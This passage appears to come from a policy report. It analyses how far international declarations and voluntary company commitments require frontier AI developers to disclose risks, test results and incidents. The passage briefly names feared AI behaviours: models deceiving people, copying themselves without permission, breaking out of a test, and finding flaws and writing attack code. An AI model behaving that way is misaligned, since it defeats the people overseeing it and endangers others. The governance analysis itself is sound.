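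The qualifier "context-appropriate" allows developers to provide less documentation for a translation tool than for a model that finds security flaws. But the governments did not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the developer does. The same is true of "as appropriate" in the Hiroshima Process text.

A second passage mentions private developers as part of the governments' own plans. The governments planned to build "risk-based policies" at home, including testing tools and evaluation metrics, "alongside increased transparency by private actors". The word "alongside" leaves unclear whether they meant to require this transparency or only expected it to happen at the same time. They added that their approaches could differ according to national circumstances and law, so a country that never passed a disclosure rule could still claim to have kept its word.

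In the Bletchley Declaration, governments also said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They wanted developers to meet it through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". That passage does not mention disclosure, and a developer could test thoroughly without telling anyone what it found.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at the University of Cambridge, read the declaration in much the same way on the day it appeared. His *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) welcomed the call for transparency about developers' plans. Six leading companies had released safety policies the week before, and he thought them a good step, but his group had found that they lacked key details. A vague plan satisfies a request for openness almost as well as a detailed one, so the declaration gave him little basis for criticising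 those companies.

### Seoul: accountability and risk thresholds

Governments adopted two main texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement.

The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) reports that the leaders agreed to advocate risk-based policies, make their countries' AI rules compatible and work through bodies such as the UN and the G7. It mentions no request for particular information from developers. The part of the agreement closest to disclosure is an annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It concerns cooperation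 between AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. The leaders wrote that their steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", and monitoring safety incidents.

The UK government announced in its press release that the cooperation "will include" sharing this information. The change from "may" to "will" makes the sharing planned rather than optional. Even under the stronger wording, the information would pass between government bodies. If the British institute found that a model gave dangerous answers in Korean, it could warn its counterpart in Seoul, but the leaders did not give either institute a right to obtain the model from its developer.

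In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers addressed developers more directly, encouraging organisations that develop or deploy AI "to promote accountability and transparency throughout the AI lifecycle". This is broader than the Bletchley Declaration because it covers existing as well as frontier AI, companies that deploy models as well as those that train them, and every stage from design to use. It is also vaguer, because the ministers dropped Bletchley's reference to plans without replacing it. They expected organisations to promote transparency "by seeking to assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts", all of which a company can do in private.

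The ministers were more concrete about their own role. They recognised that governments should establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models a developer uses only internally. They also recognised their "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed in their countries, if those models could pose severe risks. This did not require developers to give evaluators access.

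The main addition at Seoul was the idea of shared risk thresholds. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They suggested judging a model by its capabilities and tendencies, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and where people would use it.

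A threshold could make a disclosure rule much more precise. For example, the rule could require a developer to tell the regulator within a week if a model passes a specific test, rather than leaving the developer to decide which risks are serious enough to report. At Seoul, however, the ministers only planned to identify thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and the statement adopted in Paris nine months later contained none. Another press release, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". This is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the thresholds already existed.

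China endorsed the Bletchley text but is not among the signatories of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although the UK government said Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. Brazil and Ireland were also absent from the list after Bletchley, while Mexico and New Zealand were added. Freshfields observed that most of the signatories at Seoul were Western-allied democracies. That describes the leaders' declaration well but the Ministerial Statement less well, since ministers from India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia agreed to the latter. China's absence also mattered because the ministers' mild wording on external evaluations covered only models developed in their own countries, which excluded models developed in China.

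### Paris and New Delhi: transparency without an addressee

The signatories of the Paris summit statement of February 2025 listed transparency among the qualities AI should have, but they did not specify who should be transparent, about what or to whom. In the copy on the digital policy site Digital Watch, they ended by resolving to follow up on their commitments and "continue to take concrete actions" for sustainable and inclusive AI. It is hard to see how a developer's withholding a test result would be inconsistent with this text.

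The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and the new US administration disliked the statement's emphasis on inclusion. The British government complained that the text did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or address the harder questions about national security. These objections had little to do with disclosure. Because the text required almost no disclosure, the two refusals and China's signature are poor evidence of whether those governments supported openness by developers.

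The New Delhi declaration a year later had wider support. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Most of it is about spreading the benefits of AI through access to computing power, training and useful applications. On safety, its endorsers acknowledged the importance of secure and trustworthy systems and of voluntary industry-led measures.

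The New Delhi text scores about as low as the Paris one on the six questions. Governments did not tell developers to publish or report a particular kind of information, and they set no recipient or deadline. The text is also awkward to cite for a legal duty because its reference to voluntary industry measures suggests that governments were content to let companies choose. Any more specific promises developers made in New Delhi appeared in separate company commitments.

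### UN resolutions and the G7 at Evian

General Assembly resolution 78/265, which the United States proposed in March 2024, covers non-military AI. The Assembly encouraged member states to promote ways for users and third parties to discover and report technical vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. This is a form of incident reporting, but much of the information, such as a student's report that a chatbot leaked private data, would go to the developer rather than come from it. The Assembly also favoured notice and explanation when AI systems make or support decisions that affect people. Like Article 14 of the Council of Europe's convention, this helps people affected by a decision more than people assessing a model's dangers.

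UN member states went slightly further in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which they attached to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. They called on technology companies and developers to tell the public what they were doing to counter potential harms from AI-generated content, such as hate speech and discrimination. This clause specifies both who should disclose and to whom, which the governments at Bletchley and Seoul did not do in a single sentence. But it covers countermeasures, not test results, so a company could meet it by reporting how it labels synthetic images.

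The United Nations, in a timeline of its work, credited the Pact and the Compact with providing the mandate for a model of AI governance. The Compact also led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which depends on cooperation for information about models. When the panel issued a brief on loss of human control in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier developers, to engage with it (Emirati news agency WAM, 2026), but a developer can decline without giving a reason.

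The G7 leaders who met at Evian in June 2026 were preoccupied with a different kind of access: which countries could use the newest AI models. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company had taken them offline to comply, the television station KSAT reports in *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). The other leaders wanted their countries to be able to use such models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use them for cyber defence. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

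Neither outlet reports a request for developers to disclose test results or incidents. A foreign government might still learn a good deal through the trusted partners scheme, since an agency that can use a model could also test it if the contract allowed. The clearest demand for shared testing standards came from a developer. According to KSAT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the leaders for an international forum to set such standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, had the impression that "the consensus was we need something".

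### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Three months after Evian, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the most demanding of the governments' texts. The President of the Republic of Finland published it on one page, with three requests to three groups:

1. Companies should develop "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks".
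2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents".
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is far more specific than anything governments asked for at Bletchley in 2023. A company with a written plan but no outside testing would have satisfied those governments, but it would not satisfy the leaders of 2026. "Sufficient access" also rules out some token forms of access. For example, an evaluator who can use only the public chatbot for an afternoon, with all its safeguards on, cannot tell what the model would do without them.

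The leaders asked for less public disclosure than the word "transparent" may suggest. It describes the protocols, so a company has to show how it tests, but the leaders did not ask it to publish the results. They did not ask the evaluator to publish anything either. An evaluator with full access to a model could find a serious fault and report it only to the company that hired it, and the first request would still be fully met.

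The word "mandatory" is similarly ambiguous. The leaders placed mandatory testing inside protocols that companies write for themselves, and did not ask governments to legislate for it. The sentence could therefore mean only that a company's own rules must not let its staff skip the tests. The leaders probably meant something stronger, but a company's lawyer could defend the narrower reading.

Incident reporting is part of the second request, so it is the responsibility of governments. A government can share a report only after learning of the incident, and the leaders did not say how it would learn. Suppose a model under test in Canada breaks into a Danish company's servers. Denmark would hear through official channels only if the developer told the Canadian government, which then told the Danish government. The Call covers the second step and leaves the first to Canadian law or the developer's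 goodwill. The leaders also did not define a serious incident or set a time limit.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites under legally binding agreements with states, which must account for their nuclear material. An AI agency with similar powers would need a treaty, and member states would then need laws to obtain information from developers.

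#### Who endorsed it

Support for the call grew after its launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters on 22 September, one more country than at the launch. By 30 October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

The original endorsers did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India or South Korea. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies make nearly all the most capable models. Canada and Germany, the home governments of Cohere and Black Forest Labs, did endorse, but the home governments of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI did not. Von der Leyen's endorsement for the Commission does not count as France's, since she did not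 speak for the French government.

The two leading powers, the United States and China, both stayed out, perhaps for different reasons, and took different public positions. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN in the same week that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that he wanted a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". China may therefore accept some international oversight if the UN organises it and every country has a say. In the remarks The Irish Times reports, Fu discussed governance and technical standards but did not offer to make Chinese developers disclose their test results.

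### Whether the demands became obligations

Between Bletchley and the Call for Control, governments moved from encouraging developers to be open about their plans to calling for tests, outside evaluators and shared incident reports. But they asked developers for less in Paris and New Delhi than they had in Seoul, and the strongest text has the least support from the countries where developers work.

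| Text | Request to developers | US | China | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Be open about plans for handling harmful capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Promote accountability and transparency throughout the lifecycle | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Nothing specific | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nothing specific | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
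| Call for Control, 2026, at launch | Transparent protocols, testing before deployment, evaluator access | No | No | No | No |

One explanation is that a text must suit the least willing government if everyone is to accept it. All four powers endorsed only two of the texts, and asked developers for a plan in one and for nothing specific in the other. But five texts are a small sample, and the pattern might have been different if Trump had lost the 2024 election. The Biden administration took part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits, while the Trump administration, which opposes international controls, declined to endorse the Paris statement and the Call.

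None of these texts placed a legal obligation on developers. Even if the Call had said "demand" instead of "call for", it would not have legally bound a company in California. It would still not have met the third premise, because the company had promised nothing and none of the leaders behind the Call governed it. It would probably not have met the fourth either, because a court could not tell how much access is "sufficient" without a standard.

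Governments can remove any doubt about a declaration's legal force by including a disclaimer, as Britain and Norway did in November 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers from both countries committed to explore cooperation that includes exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. They signed two copies in Oslo, as they might have signed a treaty, but added that the statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The Call has no such disclaimer, but this makes little difference to developers, because a request to a third party creates no duty for that party with or without one.

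The Call may have some legal weight for the governments that endorsed it, as evidence of what a state's duty of care over its companies requires. This matters most for endorsing governments with AI developers based in their countries, but few of the leading developers are based there.

Critics of the Call wanted governments to rely on law instead. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch argued that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could already enforce existing rules, including those against computer attacks (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to introduce licensing and criminal liability for executives, and to bar non-compliant companies from its market. Aguirre leads the Future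 of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, so his demands go well beyond disclosure.

Market exclusion would suit governments that have no leading developer. PYMNTS summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr under which a group of middle powers, such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU states, would admit only models that have passed mandatory tests and independent audits. An American developer could still refuse to disclose its test results, but it would lose those customers. Its duty would come from the laws of the countries where it wanted to sell, even if Washington never endorsed the Call.

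## What developers agreed to under the Hiroshima code and at Seoul

The leaders who launched the Call for Control had no authority over most of the companies they addressed. That problem does not arise when a developer makes the promise itself. The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code of October 2023 for companies to adopt voluntarily, and at Seoul in May 2024 companies themselves agreed to a list of commitments. Disclosure is a large part of both texts.

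### The Hiroshima code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" and calls on developers to take eleven actions. Actions 3, 4 and 5 deal most directly with disclosure.

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases" of advanced systems. The governments suggested that a report cover safety evaluations, the system's capacities and limits, its risks to society, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. Because a release triggers the report, anyone can notice when a company launches an important model without one. But the governments gave their list only as an example, and each company decides which releases are significant. A model that a developer uses only internally does not trigger a report.

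Under Action 4, developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia. Examples include evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities, and attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards. In the OECD principles on which the code builds, AI actors are people and organisations, not AI agents, so the phrase fits a user who tricks a model better than a model that breaks out of a test. The breakout would still fall under dangerous "unintended capabilities". But the governments set no deadline and did not define an incident, and they wanted all such reporting to protect intellectual property. A developer that had not reported a breakout after six months could still claim to be working towards a suitable way to do so.

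Under action 5, developers should disclose their governance and risk management policies. This is the easiest of the three to satisfy because a policy reveals little that a rival or attacker could use.

The G7 wrote in several places in the code that "organizations commit" to something, such as paying attention to a model's offensive cyber capabilities, but no company had signed the code. The first premise therefore fails for any developer that has not adopted it. The governments also presented the code as a stopgap for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring" approaches.

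### The OECD's questionnaire

A company can show publicly that it has adopted the code by answering a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The G7 had promised in the code to introduce monitoring tools and later asked the OECD to develop one. The OECD launched it on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Following the code and reporting on it are both voluntary, as Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) explained.

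The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, covering how a company evaluates risks, secures its systems, reports publicly on them, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, funds safety research, and tries to spread the benefits of AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and also draws on a survey and interviews. Thirteen of the companies described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined this with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about particular models.

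The reports contained little evidence that an outsider could check. Companies described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some developers of the largest models relied heavily on documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which covered whether a company did something but not how. A model card is usually a better source on what a particular model can do.

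#### Who has filed

By the end of 2025 the OECD had published 25 reports, including ones from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) also lists Google in the first round. Another 35 reports appeared between 2 October and 19 November 2026. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in that round along with the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean school, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how many frontier developers take part.

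Meta and xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, had not filed by 19 November. Neither had Mistral AI, although it was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged in the spring to file, according to the OECD (2026). Chinese developers appear to be ineligible, because an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China does not seem to be any of these.

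#### Whether anyone checks the answers

The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to attest that its information is accurate, answer every question and file at least once every 12 months. OECD staff check that the company is from an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true.

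Companies that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on a public list, which the OECD calls the HAIP Brand, after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD stresses that being listed is neither an endorsement of a company's practices nor a certification that it complies with the code. The OECD can remove a company that files late, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that is "not in line with its submission". Removal on this last ground is the closest the procedure comes to a penalty for breaking a promise. But OECD staff don't check the substance of submissions, so they would have to learn of the problem from someone else, such as a journalist or an employee. Late filing is easier to detect. Amazon's only report was dated 31 October 2025, so under the pilot's rules its next one was overdue by 19 November 2026.

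The procedure is also unsuitable for sensitive information. Companies must not include anything confidential in a report, because the OECD does not screen or redact reports before publishing them. The OECD may ask for non-public supporting material, but the questionnaire is not a way to report a dangerous test result or an unpatched security flaw to a government.

#### What changed in 2026

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, mainly to attract smaller companies. It separates model developers from companies that build applications or only use AI, and it replaces many open questions with checklists. This should make the answers easier to compare.

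The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* adds several items that matter for frontier models. Companies describe how they define thresholds for severe risk, and a footnote to this item refers to the Seoul commitments. If they use outside red-teamers, they indicate whether a government AI safety institute takes part. They can tick the methods they use to isolate a model during testing, such as cutting off its internet access. They also explain whether they share incident reports with outsiders, which groups can receive them and what type of information they share.

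These questions still concern a company's procedures more than its findings. For example, the section on public reporting has a company tick whether its documents include a summary of test results and give a link, but the OECD does not ask for the results themselves. A company could also answer "no" when asked whether it publishes anything about capabilities and limitations, and its report would still be valid even though the company would be openly departing from action 3.

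### Who signed at Seoul

The UK government and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies and other organisations. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). Each developer is supposed to share sensitive information with the government of the country where it is headquartered.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
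|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The commitments apply only to frontier models. The signatories did not specify a test for which models qualify or who would apply it, so a company whose models have fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to report.

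### What the companies promised to publish

At the start of the text, the companies promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They acknowledge that their approaches may change as the science develops, in which case they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". A company may therefore weaken its framework, but it has promised to explain why publicly.

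In the next paragraph, the companies affirm "current best practices", which include publicly reporting "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The wording is almost identical to the heading of action 3 in the Hiroshima code. Companies thus promised what governments had requested, and they included some, such as Zhipu.ai, that cannot take part in the OECD's procedure. But the signatories left out the Hiroshima rule that each significant release should have a report, and the suggestion that the report include red-teaming results. A company that published a report two months after a release would be late under any sensible reading of best practice, but it could say that it had never promised a date. Critics later used the Seoul text in a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

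The commitments cover incidents in less detail. The companies affirm that they will "work toward information sharing" and encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, but neither promise requires a company to report its own incidents.

Clause I, the first of eight, requires a developer to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should also consider outside evaluations as appropriate, including any by the developer's home government.

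Clause II requires each company to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. The company must assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. The company should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. For example, "the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help" would be a much better threshold than "serious misuse". The signatories add, in a definition at the end of the text, that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

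The companies set these thresholds themselves. Home governments and other trusted actors should contribute "as appropriate", and the thresholds should align with any relevant international agreement that the home government has joined. Such an agreement could have made the companies' promises much stricter without changing the Seoul text, but the ministers who met there only planned to identify common thresholds.

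Under clauses III and IV, a company must set out how it will keep risks below its thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below those thresholds, though the company itself judges whether it can. Under clause V it must keep investing in its ability to do all this, and under clause VI it must follow its own commitments and give staff the responsibility and resources to carry them out.

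Clauses VII and VIII contain the main transparency promises. The UK government announced that the companies had committed to "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". This summary is fair but omits the exceptions, which determine how much a company has to publish.

### Clause VII: what a developer may keep secret

Under clause VII, a company must "provide public transparency on the implementation" of clauses I to VI. This goes further than the openness about plans that governments encouraged at Bletchley, because it covers what a company did to carry out its plan. If a company promised to test every model for cyber risks, the public should be able to learn whether it tested the latest one.

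It is less clear how much the public should learn. Clause II requires a company to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so "implementation" arguably includes the outcome of that assessment. On a narrower reading, a company could announce that it had completed its cyber tests without giving the results. The broader reading is more convincing, because a company could not show that its threshold worked without revealing whether a model had reached it.

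A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The quoted phrase may apply to both harms, so that the company must weigh each against the benefit of publishing, or only to commercial secrets, so that any increase in risk justifies withholding information. The first reading makes more sense, because almost any fact about a dangerous capability could help an attacker a little, and the second reading would therefore exempt most of what the public wants to know.

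The exception applies only "insofar as" publication would do this harm, so a company with a good reason to remove two pages from a report still has to publish the rest.

The exception is also limited to clauses I to VI. The promise to report capabilities and limitations comes earlier, in the paragraph on best practices, and has no exception. A company that withheld a capability on commercial grounds would therefore at least have to defend its silence as best practice. A critic could argue that a company may never withhold a capability on those grounds, but that probably goes too far, because best practice in computer security already includes keeping some details back.

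The companies add that they "should still share" more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate".

#### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a California developer tests an unreleased model on 200 widely used programs. The model finds 30 previously unknown flaws and writes working attack code for eight of them, which puts it past the cyber threshold in the company's safety framework.

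The developer may clearly withhold the flaws and the attack code, at least until the makers of the programs have fixed the flaws. It may also withhold the instructions its testers used to get the best results from the model, since these would save an attacker a lot of work. It can keep its training methods secret too, because they are commercially sensitive and clauses I to VI hardly cover them.

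The company would find it harder to justify withholding the overall result, eight working attacks on 200 programs. It might say that criminals would learn from the figure that the model is worth stealing, and that competitors would learn how far ahead the company is. But nobody could learn from the figure how to carry out an attack, and hospitals and software makers would learn that they have less time to install fixes. The company should publish the figure under the balancing test, but it could keep the figure secret if any increase in risk is enough to justify withholding it.

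The strongest case is for publishing that the model crossed the threshold and, in general terms, how the company responded. Without this information, the public would know the company's rule but not that it had been triggered. The signatories set no deadline, so the company could reasonably wait a few weeks to make urgent fixes, but waiting a year would be less reasonable.

The developer makes all these decisions. The signatories appointed no one to review them and gave governments no right to see the withheld material to check whether the company had a good reason. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, after reports that some developers had not yet given the UK's institute the early access they had agreed to (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak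 for themselves".

Strictly, the wording doesn't require developers to tell the US government anything. "Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the clauses, and "as appropriate" lets the developer decide what to share and when. A sensible developer would share its detailed test results, its test method and any flaw that threatens essential services with the government. It might hold back some flaws until the software makers had fixed them, because intelligence agencies also exploit unpatched flaws.

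The word "still" nevertheless gives the sentence some force, because it shows that the companies expected to share information with someone even when it was too dangerous to publish. If the California developer withheld the result from the public because of the danger and also told no trusted actor, it would struggle to explain why sharing was not appropriate. If it had told a private evaluator, it could cite that as sharing. Clause VII would also give it no reason to contact the German government, even if half of the vulnerable programs ran in German hospitals, because its home government is in Washington.

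### Clause VIII: outsiders, "if at all"

In clause VIII, the companies promise to explain how outside actors such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of the companies' models, judging whether their safety framework is adequate, and checking whether they follow it.

The words "if at all" mean that a company does not have to involve anyone. It could write: "Two outside laboratories tested our model for biological risks. No outside body reviewed our safety framework or checks whether we follow it." That would satisfy the clause and help readers judge how far to trust the company's other statements.

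Clause VIII has no exception for risk or commercial secrets and is not qualified by "as appropriate". A company that says nothing about outside involvement has therefore not kept its promise, whatever its reasons. But the signatories did not specify how much detail to give, whether each model needs a separate explanation, or even whether the explanation must be public. The heading above clauses VII and VIII refers only to transparency towards "external actors, including governments", so a company might claim that a letter to a ministry was enough.

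### Which promises a company could be caught breaking

At Seoul, the companies made promises about their own conduct, so the first and third premises hold. The second, that the parties meant to be legally bound, is doubtful because they called their commitments voluntary. The fourth, that a breach can be distinguished from compliance, holds for some clauses but not others.

| Promise | Definite enough to breach? | Why |
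|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Yes | It has a date, a document and a public audience |
| Explain changes of approach publicly | Mostly | A changed framework without reasons is a breach, but small changes may not count |
| Report capabilities and limitations publicly | In part | Publishing nothing is a breach; the timing and level of detail are open |
| Work toward information sharing | No | Almost any effort would do |
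| I: assess risks before deployment | Yes, but hard to see | An outsider needs the company's records to know whether it did so |
| II: set and explain thresholds | Mostly | A framework without thresholds is a breach; "severe" and "intolerable" are open |
| III and IV: set out precautions and procedures | Mostly | A reader can look for them in the framework |
| IV: do not deploy if risks stay too high | In part | The company assesses the remaining risk |
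| V: keep investing in better methods | No | There is no minimum |
| VI: follow clauses I to V and assign resources | In part | It is as definite as the clause in question; "sufficient" is open |
| VII: public transparency on implementation | In part | Complete silence is a breach; partial silence may fall under the exception |
| VII: share more with trusted actors | Barely | "Should" and "as appropriate" leave the choice to the company |
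| VIII: explain the role of outsiders | Mostly | No explanation is a breach; the depth is open |

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, links to each company's framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so anyone can compare that list with the list of signatories. Outsiders could not compile a similar list for sensitive information shared with home governments, because they would not know what a company had found or whom it had told.

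The promises are generally most definite about a company's policies and least definite about what it has learned about a particular model. It is fairly easy to show that a company has no safety framework, but much harder to prove that it published too little about a dangerous capability, even though that information would be more useful to the people at risk. The Hiroshima code is better in this respect because it links reports to releases, but a company that has not adopted the code breaks no promise by ignoring it.

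A smaller problem is that the signatories did not provide for companies that joined late. If the original deadline applied to the four companies that signed in February 2025, they had three days to publish a framework. A reasonable interpreter might allow them longer.

### The companies' commitments in New Delhi

Companies made another set of promises at the summit in India, where the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

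The companies agreed to publish statistics on how people use their systems, based on anonymised and aggregated data, to help governments understand the effect of AI on jobs and the economy. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) gives the next AI summit as the deadline. The companies also agreed to evaluate how well their models work in selected languages and cultural contexts, and to work with local organisations on tests for languages that existing evaluations neglect.

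Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these "safety commitments", but neither contains a promise to disclose risks. A company could report that a fifth of its users in India ask for help with programming without disclosing whether its model can attack a power grid. The statistics might reveal some misuse if a company included a category for it, but the companies' stated purpose is economic.

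The language tests are a little more relevant to safety. A model that refuses in English to explain how to make a poison might explain it in Tamil, and testing its safeguards in Tamil would reveal this. But the companies promised to evaluate multilingual capabilities, which need not include safeguards. The wording the OECD quotes in its new questionnaire also does not require them to publish the results.

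The promise on usage statistics has a clear subject and a deadline, so it would satisfy the fourth premise more easily than clause VII would. The OECD has already added a question about this promise to the Hiroshima questionnaire. Companies addressed risk disclosure again nine months later, in the Paris Call.

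## What developers agreed to in late 2026

Companies addressed risk disclosure again on 9 November 2026, this time in a document they shared with governments. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, developers of frontier models "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", which is the most direct disclosure promise in the series of declarations. Two other texts from the same autumn, the White House Accord and the Dumfries House Principles, included companies that did not join the Paris Call, but they contain much less on disclosure.

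### Who signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video.

Governments have published different lists of signatories. On 9 November, Canada's Prime Minister named six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and noted that the list "is being updated". The Dutch government listed nine governments the next morning, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Global News had already counted Japan among the first endorsers, and the Dutch list suggests this was correct. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still gave six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, perhaps relying on the earlier list.

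The Dutch list has nine companies because it leaves out Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer. It also names no civil society organisations. The Dutch government did not explain either change. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, or an official may have dropped it by mistake, so it is unsafe to cite the Call against that company without checking whether it is still a signatory. The Dutch list appears to be the latest one published, although the Call remains open to new signatories.

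Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or xAI. Of the 20 organisations that had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed in Paris. A critic who wants to hold Google to an international promise about disclosure therefore still has to cite the Seoul commitments.

The promise may also cover fewer companies than the lists suggest. It applies to "developers of frontier models", a term the signatories did not define. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly qualify. Hugging Face mainly hosts models others built, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Any of these three could say it has no frontier model and so nothing to disclose.

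### The disclosure clause

The clause answers the first three of the six questions fairly well. Developers are the ones who must act, they used the firm verb "commit", and they specified three kinds of information. They left the other questions open by naming no recipient, format, deadline or penalty.

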